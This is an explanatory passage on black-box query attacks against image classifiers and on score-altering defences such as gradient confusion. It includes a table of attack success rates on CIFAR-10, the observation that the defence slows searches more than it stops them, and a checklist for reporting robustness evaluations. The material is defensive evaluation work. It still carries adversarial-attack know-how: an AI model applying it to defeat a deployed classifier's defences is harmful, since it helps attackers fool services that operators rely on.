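Finite-difference BFGS needs 3,073 queries to estimate a single gradient on a CIFAR-10 picture, so with a limit of 1,000 queries it fails regardless of how robust the classifier is. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) applied the same limit to an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, and Square Attack succeeded 99.4% of the time with an average of 112 queries.

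Athalye and colleagues object to artificial limits on an attacker's computation. They argue that a classifier that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. But queries to a hosted service cost money, and services often limit their rate. At Clarifai's 2018 price, every extra 100,000 queries cost at least $240. A defence that raises the number of queries can therefore make attacks on many pictures too expensive, even if it can't stop an attack on one valuable target. It doesn't protect against adversarial examples made on a substitute model, or against an attacker who has an encrypted copy of the model and can query it freely.

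Defences that only alter the scores are also easy to add, because the classifier needs no retraining. Javeri and colleagues' defence, gradient confusion, changes the returned probabilities so that a gradient estimated from them points away from the true one. They compared it with other defences on CIFAR-10, allowing each attack at most 1,000 queries per picture. The last three columns show how often each attack succeeded when it could change each pixel value by at most 0.05.

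| Defence | Loss of accuracy | Square Attack | SignHunter | Bandit attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Input noise | 1% | 80.5% | 66.5% | 41.5% |
| Output noise | 0.6% | 64.1% | 38.8% | 47.7% |
| Random scaling of logits | 0% | 47.3% | 21.1% | 25.1% |
| AAA, wave-shaped version | 0.1% | 43.4% | 32.1% | 38.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 0% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 28.1% |

These are large reductions for little or no loss of accuracy, but gradient confusion makes each prediction take about 15% longer. It also changed the probabilities on ImageNet, which matters to anyone who relies on the classifier's confidence. The changes totaled 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 0.29 of the probability from some classes to others.

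The defence also seems more likely to slow a search than to stop it. On ten ImageNet pictures, the average angle between the apparent and true gradients ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees. A small enough step against the apparent gradient still lowers the true loss whenever the angle is below 90 degrees. Measuring success rates at 10,000 and 100,000 queries would show how much protection remains.

### What an evaluator should report

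Someone reading a negative result needs to know whether the search had a fair chance of succeeding.

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Labels, top scores or all scores; number of decimals; any noise; any related data or models available | Determines which attacks are possible |
| Loss | The formula, and whether it uses probabilities, their logarithms or logits | Some losses go flat when the classifier is confident |
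| Probing step | Its size, how it was chosen and the measured noise level | A step that is too small can return zero or noise |
| Query budget | The limit per picture, including failed runs, and success rates at several limits | Separates slow searches from unsuccessful ones |
| Restarts | The number of starting points and values of c | A single run may stop at a local minimum |
| Second attack | A method that doesn't estimate gradients, such as random search or a label-only attack | It is less likely to fail for the same reason |

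The report should also give the input samples, the distance measure, the largest allowed change and the software version. For a defended classifier, it should include accuracy on unaltered inputs and any change in the scores. If a search fails on all 100 randomly chosen pictures, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

Athalye and colleagues recommend counting a picture as robust only if every attack fails on it. Reporting only the best attack's success rate can understate how many pictures are vulnerable. Javeri and colleagues tested gradient confusion with two adapted attacks, which succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of ImageNet pictures, and reported 30.1% as the worst case. The combined rate could be as high as 54.1% if the attacks succeeded on entirely different pictures.

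A complete result might read as follows, with invented numbers. For 55 of 100 correctly classified digit pictures, L-BFGS with forward differences found a change of Euclidean length below 1.5 that altered the label. It used the margin loss on 32-bit probabilities, a probing step of 0.001, five starting points and at most 200,000 queries per picture. Square Attack succeeded on 60 pictures with the same limits, and at least one of the two attacks succeeded on 72. The classifier's accuracy under attack is therefore at most 28% on these pictures.
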